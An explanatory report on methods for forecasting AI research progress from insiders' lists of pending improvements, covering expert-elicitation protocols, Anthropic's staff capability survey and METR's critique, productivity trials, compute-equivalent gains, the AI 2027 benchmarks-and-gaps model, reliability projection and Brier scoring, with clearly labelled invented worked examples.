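Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method, the best-known procedure for questioning a panel, in the 1950s. Participants answer privately, and an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. They repeat this until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier for participants to disagree with their boss. But because they never talk to one another, two people can understand a question differently for several rounds without finding out.

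The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which came out of research on expert judgement in ecology and biosecurity, keeps the private answers and adds a discussion. It would work like this for the gain from entry A.

In the first stage, each insider investigates the question alone and gives four numbers in this order: the lowest plausible gain, the highest plausible gain, the best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from choosing a best estimate and then adding a little on either side.

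The organiser then puts everyone's confidence on the same footing. To convert a range to 80% confidence, the organiser stretches or shrinks each side in proportion:

lower bound = best − (best − lowest) × 80 / confidence

upper bound = best + (highest − best) × 80 / confidence

Suppose an insider gives a low estimate of 0.6 doublings, a high estimate of 1.35 and a best guess of 0.9, with 60% confidence in the range. Rescaled to 80% confidence, the lower bound becomes 0.9 − 0.3 × 80/60 = 0.5 and the upper bound becomes 0.9 + 0.45 × 80/60 = 1.5. The conversion is crude, but without it, ranges given with different levels of confidence would not be comparable.

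In the discussion, the insiders see all the answers without names and suggest possible reasons for the high and low ones. They don't have to agree. Suppose the discussion reveals that one insider's best estimate was 2.4 doublings because that person had included the long tasks of entry B. A Delphi summary might not have revealed this misunderstanding.

Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the results. The invented panel ends up with these numbers, all converted to 80% ranges. Insider 5 is the one who misunderstood the question.

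| Insider | Lower bound | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The insiders also give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability that the fix ships within four months, and go through the same rounds. The forecaster should keep the individual answers as well as the averages. If two people say 95% and three say 70%, the average is 80%, but the two may know something about the release schedule that the others don't.

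The protocol is time-consuming. If a list has twenty entries, and each needs four numbers for the gain and three for the probability, each person gives 140 answers per round. Many participants in METR's survey complained of fatigue after far less arithmetic, so it makes sense to collect entries informally first and put only the largest through the full protocol.

### Cooke's method of weighting experts

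A simple average gives everybody equal influence. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to give more influence to people who judge their own uncertainty well. The organiser prepares about ten or more test questions from the same field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

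Those three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth will land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the shares that actually occurred s₁ to s₄. The gap between them is

D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where an empty bin counts as zero. For a well-calibrated expert answering N questions, 2N × D roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would show a gap at least this large by bad luck.

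Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first expert, five true answers fall in each of the two middle bins, so D is 0.105 and the calibration score is 0.55. The second expert gives ranges that are too narrow and too low. One true answer falls below the expert's range, two fall in the lower middle bin, three in the upper middle bin, and four above the range, so D is 0.617 and the calibration score is 0.006.

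An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If the first expert's information score is 1 and the second's is 2, their weights are about 0.55 and 0.013. After scaling the weights to sum to 1, the first expert, who is well calibrated, has 98% of the influence. Cooke's method can also drop anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off.

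Ten test questions give little basis for ignoring a colleague's forecast. By construction, roughly one well-calibrated expert in ten will score below 0.1. Good test questions are also scarce inside an AI company, where people already know the published benchmark scores. The organiser could ask about results that another team expects next month, or about old catalogue entries from before the expert joined. But an expert who is good at guessing next month's results may not be good at year-long forecasts about an untried fix. With five insiders and no record of their past answers, equal weights are a sensible start, and the organiser can also calculate Cooke's weights to see whether they would change the forecast.

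### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Early in 2026, in a question much like a catalogue entry, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because the model had passed most of the company's automated tests of research ability, so the tests could no longer show that it fell short of an entry-level researcher.

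Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of the last five had also given answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that 0 of the 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement. In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

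METR examined the survey in March and April. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage. It rated this as a significant problem, and did the same for its doubt that people can give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work at all.

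METR rated several other faults as minor. The sample was small, at sixteen people. The survey's opening line described it as one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a risk level, and the table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both phrases could nudge people towards a low answer. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a more capable model, and such an answer may be harder to defend in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. A discussion stage like the one in IDEA is useful, but it should also include some of the people who answered "unlikely", since they may have misread the question just as easily.

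One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR treated the miscount as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from this model was very low, but mainly because of its own test results and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a key field of research.

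Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 people for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model, but reported the first answers without follow-up. One person thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had before. Five of 18 is almost the same share as the initial five of 16 for the weaker model, so the first answers seem to depend at least as much on how people interpret "replacement" as on what the model can do.

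### A pilot study with a careful definition

METR had tried a more formal approach in August 2025 with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get good forecasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports what 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters thought about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI, but they were not a panel of company insiders, and METR warned that they did not represent AI experts in general.

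"AI progress will triple in speed" is as hard to check as "a GPT-3 moment", so the organisers turned it into a question about effective compute. They asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. They defined the growth between two models as how many times as much compute the older model's algorithms would have needed to match the newer model, if a team had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. A hypothetical panel of experts would decide whether two models were equally good by judging their relative economic value.

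The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to suppose that AI systems had surpassed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. This is a good reason to ask insiders separately whether a fix will work and how much it will help if it does, because people who disagree about a forecast may disagree about only one of those things.

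METR found signs that some participants understood the question differently despite the long definition. The medians are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

Interviews are better for finding entries than for putting numbers on them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, roughly following a 2024 study for which David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers. Those stages make useful prompts, since a person asked only for "pending improvements" will tend to name whatever they are working on themselves. One participant in METR's pilot cited Owen's interviews as some evidence that originality and open-ended planning matter a great deal for speeding up AI research.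 Entry A is based on the prices and common faults of reinforcement learning environments that Barber and Denain gathered in 18 interviews. In a separate interview study, Leibowich and colleagues asked researchers how full automation of AI research might change the pace of progress, but that question concerns the more distant future and is less useful for a one-year list.

### How well people judge gains in their own work

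The best evidence that skilled people can misjudge such gains comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

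Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts who had read a detailed description of the study were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine learning specialists 38%.

Hours of direct experience had barely changed the developers' minds. An engineer might similarly misremember how much a past fix helped, then base the estimate for the next one on that memory. Unlike the developers, AI companies can train a small model with and without a fix and compare the results. A forecaster should note next to each gain whether it comes from such an experiment or from an impression.

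The trial's result applies to AI tools from early 2025, and METR tried to update it with a second trial that began that August. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Among those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates of time saved unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks it likely that developers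 gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't reliably estimate the increase from the second trial.

It also can't show whether people still overestimate the gain. METR's survey of 349 workers gives weak evidence that some do. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could look at the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in the value of their work. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate, though it may also have made them too cautious. If it did make them more accurate, showing insiders how their own earlier estimates turned out would be an easy way to improve new ones.

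Records of actual work offer another check, though they can overstate the gains. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated from logs that seven of its technical staff finished AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The analysis treats those figures as a soft upper bound on the increase in value produced, because people who do some tasks ten times faster do not create ten times as much value.

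Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with Mythos Preview when its technical staff estimated that they were, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* pointed out that the company had not made clear what this meant. On one straightforward reading, the AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had less than doubled in speed, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If an improvement in the catalogue is expected to double researchers' productivity, the forecaster therefore cannot assume that it will double the speed of progress.

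Staff had also credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks of internal use. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but either smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic says it checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated. Still, an enthusiastic first report is a poor basis for an entry on the list, and waiting a few weeks before adding one does little harm to a one-year forecast.

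Lambert thinks researchers are optimistic because they generalise from the part of their work that AI has changed most. They see models rapidly getting better at engineering and infrastructure, and conclude that AI will soon be better than they are at the whole job. Lambert agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, but doubts that this will make the models very different in nature. The explanation for researchers' optimism is one observer's untested guess after a week in San Francisco, but it fits the comments in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey. Several people there thought the model had enough "raw power" for an entry-level researcher's work, while others found that it lacked taste and struggled to revise its plans. A forecaster can allow for this possibility by asking insiders about engineering and research judgement separately.

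### Incentives and secrecy

Insiders may have reasons to overstate or understate pending improvements, depending on how their answers will be used. A company raising money, or a team that wants more computing power, benefits from a long list with large gains. In Anthropic's survey, the incentive was to understate the model's abilities, because a finding that it could replace a researcher would have brought additional safety requirements. Insiders are more likely to be candid if nobody's budget or safety rating depends on their answers and they know someone will later compare those answers with what happened. Asking people about other teams' improvements also helps.

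Secrecy is harder to deal with because it can remove the most important entries. Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend on Anthropic's capabilities index. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, made without significant help from AI. It shared more detail with outside reviewers but would not publish it, calling it research-sensitive. A list compiled from public remarks a few months earlier would probably have omitted those advances. Public lists are therefore likely to lack some of the largest gains, while widely discussed improvements, such as better environments, appear several times under different names.

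An insider can give a fix's gain, date and probability without describing it, but then nobody else can check whether it overlaps with other fixes or judge whether the numbers are reasonable. An outside reviewer with access to the full list can do both. METR reviewed Anthropic's survey in roughly this way. It saw unpublished material, including the survey questions, under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic kept the right to veto publication of the review, but in the end removed nothing. A company could also leave a sealed copy of its list with the reviewer, who would open it at the end of the year and publish how many of the fixes had arrived.

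## How to turn the list into a predicted gain

To turn a list into a forecast, the forecaster has to put every gain in the same unit, add the gains up, and correct the total for overlapping entries and unlisted improvements. The corrections can affect the forecast more than the entries do. In the invented example, the same five entries give a time horizon of 29 hours or 69 hours, depending on whether the forecaster corrects for unlisted improvements.

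### Putting the gains in one unit

Ideally, the company measures a fix in the same unit as the forecast. For example, if it runs the same model on METR's tasks with and without a memory tool, the gain is the number of doublings between the two time horizons. But companies measure many fixes in other ways, such as by a maths benchmark score or a small model's loss, and the forecaster then has to estimate how many doublings the improvement is worth.

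The usual one is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its performance without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C and the improvement.
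3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to do equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer was a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks of maths and factual knowledge, so the gain there was more than 20. The tools made no significant difference to translation, so the gain there was about 1.

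Davidson and colleagues interpolated when they had no larger model for a direct comparison. For example, one technique raised a small model's maths score by 8 percentage points, and a model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher than the small model did without the technique. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the technique's gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

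| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67 on hard maths benchmarks, about 5 on easier ones |
| Teaching the model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on maths and factual knowledge, none on translation |
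| Prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9 on several benchmarks, less on others |
| Having people check each step of the reasoning when training a model to pick the best answer | About 8 on a maths benchmark |

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. These results come from models of 2023 and earlier. Training on human preferences, for example, has long been standard, so no company can get that gain again.

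The largest numbers are also the least trustworthy. InstructGPT's 3,900 comes from a test of what its developers had trained it to do. A figure can also be high because extra compute barely helps on that benchmark, so any improvement looks large by comparison. Researchers tend to publish the comparisons that make their technique look best. The measure also doesn't work when a model without the improvement can't do the task at all, as often happens with scaffolding.

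To convert a compute-equivalent gain into doublings, the forecaster needs to know how much effective compute one doubling usually takes. Redwood Research guessed that effective compute grows 16-fold a year. If the invented time horizon doubles three times in that year, each doubling corresponds to a factor of 16^(1/3), or about 2.5:

doublings = ln(compute-equivalent gain) / ln(2.5)

A gain of 1.6 then equals half a doubling. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 would equal nine doublings, enough to take an 8-hour horizon to about two working years, which is absurd for a technique that didn't improve results on many benchmarks. The conversion is reasonable only for gains measured on a broad set of tasks or on tasks like those in the forecast, and even then the error in the 16 carries over into the result.

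### Gains that depend on scale

Companies test most ideas on small models because testing them on large ones costs too much. A small test is a good guide only if the improvement helps large models as much as small ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, checked this for well-known pretraining improvements. They removed modern components one at a time from a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Most components had each saved less than half of the compute, and the total gain was under tenfold. These savings also changed little as the models grew.

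By contrast, the gain from switching to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, grew with scale. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2017's training runs, the factor is about 77. In the researchers' reconstruction, the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data account for 88% of the efficiency gained by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. That share depends on a very long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, but they measured the widening gap directly.

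Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of an improvement whose value grows with scale. It is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ calculations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. At the exchange rate above, that is a tenth of a doubling in the small run and one and a half doublings in the large one. An insider who had seen only the small run would probably leave the improvement off the list. Other gains may shrink as models grow, so small runs can also overstate an improvement's value. The forecaster should ask for the gain at two or more scales, extrapolate to the size of next year's training run, and treat an entry tested at only one small scale as a guess.

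Davidson also describes how companies probably measure their overall algorithmic progress. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and would have needed 10²⁶ to match it with its 2025 algorithms. The gain is about 3.3. If the company instead tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵, it might find that the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5. A catalogue should use 3.3, because next year's model will train at next year's scale. The lower figure is a better guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, since companies probably make the comparison every few months and compute grows little in between.

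A shortage of chips would therefore lower the value of some entries. In the extreme case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough compute to use it. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they knew compute was growing. If so, a company that couldn't get more chips might look for improvements that work at its present scale, and the old list would be a poor guide to what it found.

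### Adding up the entries

Suppose the invented company has updated its list since the panel met. It has split entry B in two because the first batch of long training tasks is nearly ready. It has lowered the probability for C because an early trial of the memory tool went badly. For D, test runs showed that correcting the pretraining errors is worth a compute-equivalent gain of 1.6, or about two-thirds of a doubling. That is less than the panel had guessed, but the correction is now more likely to work. All the figures are invented.

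| Entry | Fix | Gain if it works (doublings) | Probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Audit and repair faulty graders | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B1 | Add the first batch of long tasks | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B2 | Add several thousand more | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| C | Add a memory tool | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| D | Correct the pretraining errors | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Total | | 3.25 | | 2.33 |

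Each fix's expected gain is the gain it would bring if it worked, multiplied by the probability that it works. The expected gains add up to 2.33 doublings, which would take the 8-hour horizon to about 40 hours. A forecaster who ignored the probabilities would add up 3.25 doublings and predict 76 hours, but all five fixes would have to work, which has a 17% chance if they succeed or fail independently.

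Adding up the gains still assumes that they don't affect each other. Davidson and colleagues suspected in 2023 that combined improvements would deliver much less than the product of their individual gains, but they lacked the data to check. Gundlach and colleagues later tested this on a set of components. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the combination gave 7.9-fold. Measured in doublings, the combined gain was about a third smaller than the sum of the individual gains.

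The one-third figure is a useful reference point, but it comes from parts of small neural networks, and nobody knows whether training tasks and scaffolding overlap to the same degree. Some fixes may even reinforce each other. A model learns little from long tasks with broken graders, so B1 could be worth more once A is done. The most direct approach is to ask the insiders how much gain they expect from each overlapping pair together.

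The invented forecaster chooses a cut of 20%, partly because D doesn't overlap with any other item. That leaves 1.86 doublings, or about 29 hours. A cut of a third would have left 1.55 doublings, or about 23 hours.

The total also needs a range. If the fixes succeed or fail independently, uncertainty about which ones will work gives the uncorrected sum a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings. But they may share a cause of failure, such as a delayed release. A correlation of 0.2 between every pair raises the standard deviation to 0.84, and uncertainty about the size of each gain raises it further. Correlation makes very good and very bad years more likely without changing the expected total. With more entries and wider ranges, simulating the year a few thousand times is easier than calculating the spread by hand.

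### Benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, drew on a forecast of this kind, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). That forecast estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Its "benchmarks and gaps" method adds up the months needed to reach a fixed goal, whereas a catalogue adds up the gains expected by a fixed date.

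They first estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. They set the top at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average with eight hours per task. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Then they listed what an AI with that score still couldn't do and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, made its own estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

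| Gap | What the AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long coding tasks that come with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
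| Specialisation | Work on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times faster, with 30 copies per engineer | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever else turns out to be missing | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The estimate for engineering complexity shows how much judgement went into these numbers. Lifland guessed that the larger codebases added as much difficulty as quadrupling the amount of code would. That is two doublings at about three months each, or six months, which Lifland then halved because nothing else about the tasks was getting harder at the same time. The ranges were also wide, with Lifland's 80% range for feedback loops running from 0.8 to 45 months.

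A simulation drew a length for each gap from these ranges, with a correlation of 0.7 because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too. It added up the months, then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research. The median arrival date was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, mainly to better account for diminishing returns to research, and the median moved to 2030.

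A computational physicist who read the code found that the simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had entered their own saturation dates instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the curve implied. They replied that they had deliberately adjusted the curve's result by judgement but should have said so more clearly. They also accepted that the benchmark step might be unnecessary, since they had designed it before METR published its time horizons.

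The physicist also objected to how the forecasters modelled the growth of time horizons. They gave a probability of 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total (4.5 / 0.1). The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or a few nanoseconds. The forecasters conceded that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary, but still thought that growth could speed up, because going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may take less new skill than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. The choice of curve matters less in the benchmarks-and-gaps model than in their simpler extrapolation of time horizons, because the curve covers only part of the progress that the benchmarks-and-gaps model forecasts.

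The deepest disagreement was about whether to model things without data. The physicist argued that nobody can check guesses about gaps in a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that each extra part of a model needs its own justification. The forecasters, who paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes, answered that leaving out an important factor is also a guess, and that their model was still the least bad available. Both sides have a point. Listing the gaps let outsiders see which estimates they disputed, but the simulation made personal judgements look more like measurements than they were.

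Another critic pointed out that estimating the gaps from benchmark progress is biased, because companies improve fastest at what they can measure, and a gap is on the list precisely because no good measure of it exists. Lifland and Jurkovic partly anticipated this. Lifland wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had been repeatedly surprising, while the effect on real work was smaller than expected. The same bias can affect a catalogue if insiders judge a fix for vague, messy work by how quickly earlier fixes raised benchmark scores.

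The authors have since changed their approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding and gives each a weight. By then, the authors judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in their scenario.

### What lists leave out

Some critics doubted that anyone could list all the gaps. One argument in *Comments on AI 2027* was that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the original ones. Someone replied there that it had been clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would not be nearly enough, but agreed that chess was a warning, because people once thought it required general intelligence.

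The forecasters allowed for omissions with an "other gaps" row, which makes up 13% of the sum of Lifland's medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. All of them still thought this allowance was too small. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch warned that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Its overall forecast was nearly two years later than its model's, and Lifland's was also about two years later.

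Omitting an improvement from the catalogue makes the predicted gain too small. Omitting a gap has the opposite effect, because it makes the predicted arrival date too early.

Over several years, a list can miss most of what matters. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025, Epoch AI) reproduces AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits answering questions, understanding texts, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities people cared about most by 2025. A list of pending improvements from 2016 would probably also have missed the transformer, which appeared only the following year. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works better for tasks AI can already do to some degree than for tasks it can't do at all.

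An insiders' list is much harder to get right over nine years than over one, and insiders expect some improvements that surprise the public. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which could sustain a long chain of reasoning because of a new training method. Rumours of the method had circulated for a long time under code names, so a good panel might have listed it. But Second Thoughts also argues that some weaknesses become visible only once AI reaches the limits of the current approach, and a panel can't list fixes for those weaknesses before anyone has noticed them.

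Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they test a machine, find faults and want to predict how often it will fail once they have fixed them. Snyder, Fregeau and Spalding (2014), in *Discrete Reliability Projection*, describe a formula for this known as the Crow or AMSAA projection, which dates from 1983. With some of the symbols changed for clarity, it is

projected failure rate = λ_A + Σ (1 − dᵢ) λᵢ + d̄ × c b T^(b−1)

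- λ_A is the failure rate from faults that the engineers don't intend to fix.
- λᵢ is the failure rate from fault i, which they have found and will fix.
- dᵢ is the share of those failures that the fix removes, and d̄ is the average of these shares.
- T is the length of the test so far.
- c and b describe how quickly new faults have turned up. The number of different faults found by time t is roughly c × tᵇ, so c b T^(b−1) is the rate at which new ones are still appearing when the test ends.

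The first two terms cover the known faults. The third covers faults the test has not revealed, and it is large if engineers were still finding new ones when the test ended. Without this term, a team that had completely fixed every fault it found would predict that its machine never fails.

Snyder and colleagues analyse data from a missile programme, mainly with a related method designed for single-use systems. Of 27 firings, 16 (59%) succeeded and 11 failed, because of seven different faults. The engineers expected each fix to remove between 70% and 95% of the failures from its fault. The projected success rate after the fixes is 93% if those seven were the only possible faults and 82% if there were 50. Assuming an unlimited number barely changes the 82%. The Crow projection gives about 75–77% when each firing counts as an hour of testing. Treating the list of faults as complete therefore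 lowers the projected failure rate from 18% or more to 7%.

This applies to AI only by analogy, and AI forecasters have no standard version of it. Still, a forecaster can track how quickly new entries turn up. If the ninth and tenth insiders are still naming large improvements that nobody else mentioned, the list is far from complete. *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a US Department of Defense handbook, also advises engineers to check that a plan doesn't require fixes to be more effective than past ones were. A forecaster could likewise compare the insiders' estimated gains and probabilities with how past improvements turned out.

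The analogy with undiscovered faults is imperfect because those faults are already in the machine, while researchers will invent some of next year's improvements after the interviews. Interviews can't reveal those improvements, so the forecaster also needs to know how much past lists missed.

Suppose that, after the same cuts for probability and overlap, the invented company's past lists accounted for 60% of the gain that followed. Dividing 1.86 by 0.6 gives 3.1 doublings, or about 69 hours. The result is very sensitive to that percentage. It would be 40 hours at 80% and about 200 hours at 40%. One or two old lists are too few to establish which percentage is right.

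Dividing by 0.6 also means assuming that a longer list comes with more unlisted improvements. The Crow formula instead adds a separate amount for what is unknown. Here both methods give 3.1 doublings, since adding the missing 1.24 to 1.86 also makes 3.1. But if next year's list came to 3 doublings after the cuts, dividing by 0.6 would give 5, while adding the usual 1.24 would give 4.24. Adding is safer if the list is longer only because the panel was more thorough.

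The corrected figure is close to the 3 doublings, or 64 hours, that came from extending the invented trend, but this is weak confirmation because the 60% comes from comparing old lists with the same progress that makes up the trend. If the horizon gained 3 doublings a year and past lists accounted for 1.8 of them, dividing this list's 1.86 doublings by 0.6 is the same as multiplying the usual 3 doublings by 1.86/1.8. The list adds only the information that its total is about 3% larger than usual.

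## How to score both kinds of forecast

Suppose that after a year the best model's 50% time horizon has risen from 8 hours to 100, or 3.64 doublings. Extrapolating the trend gave a forecast of 3 doublings. The insiders' list gave a forecast of 1.86 before the correction for unlisted improvements and 3.1 after it. The corrected list was closest, but the trend's error was only 0.1 doublings larger, and these errors don't reflect how confident each forecast was.

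Each entry in the list is a prediction, and so is the total. A trend has no entries, so the two methods have to be compared on their totals. Scoring the entries too helps explain why the list's total was right or wrong.

### Scoring the entries

Whether a fix worked on time is a yes-or-no question. The usual score for a probability p on such a question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

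Here y is 1 if the fix worked by its date and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

When the penalty is the squared error, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an insider believes that a fix has an 80% chance of working. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the expected penalty would be 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%. With the square, the expected penalties are 0.16 and 0.20, and 80% is the best possible answer. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) says that Brier, in 1950, was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit.

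These are the invented company's results:

| Entry | Stated probability | Worked on time? | Brier score | Measured gain (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (repair graders) | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| B1 (first long tasks) | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| B2 (more long tasks) | 0.5 | No | 0.25 | |
| C (memory tool) | 0.6 | No | 0.36 | |
| D (correct pretraining errors) | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.4 |

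The insiders' average Brier score is 0.14. Suppose 70% of the entries on the company's earlier lists worked on time. Someone who gave each of the five entries a 70% chance without reading it would have scored 0.25. The insiders therefore seem to have known something about which fixes would work, though five entries is a very small sample.

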